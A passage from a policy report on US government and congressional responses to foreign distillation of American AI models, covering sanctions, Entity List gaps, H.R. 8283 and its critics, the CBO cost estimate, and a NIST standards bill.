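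Bessent's wording implies that some distillation doesn't cross the line, but he didn't say where the line is. His phrase could refer to false accounts, hidden reasoning or volume, and each reading would cover different companies. The ambiguity matters less than it would in court, because the government can impose sanctions without first winning a trade-secret case.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List over distillation. Listing a company might not stop it from distilling. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as a controlled item, so a listed company could lose access to American goods while a US provider could still legally answer its prompts. CNAS recommends that the president close this gap with an emergency order.

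Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April 2026. The bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would require the Secretary of State to assess which foreign entities are doing this and publish a list of attackers, who could face sanctions and a place on the Entity List. FDD Action also describes distillation as something China does instead of training its own models, which is wrong because the student model still has to be trained.

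*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics' objections to the bill. They argue that its definition relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, since the list could otherwise rest on what AI companies report about their rivals. Such a summary would be an improvement, because the public currently has no independent check on the providers' counts.

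The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In its cost estimate of 28 May, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a student magazine at Brown University, urged the federal government to pass it.

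A narrower proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, reached the House on 22 October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The bill went to the House science committee. Both bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027.
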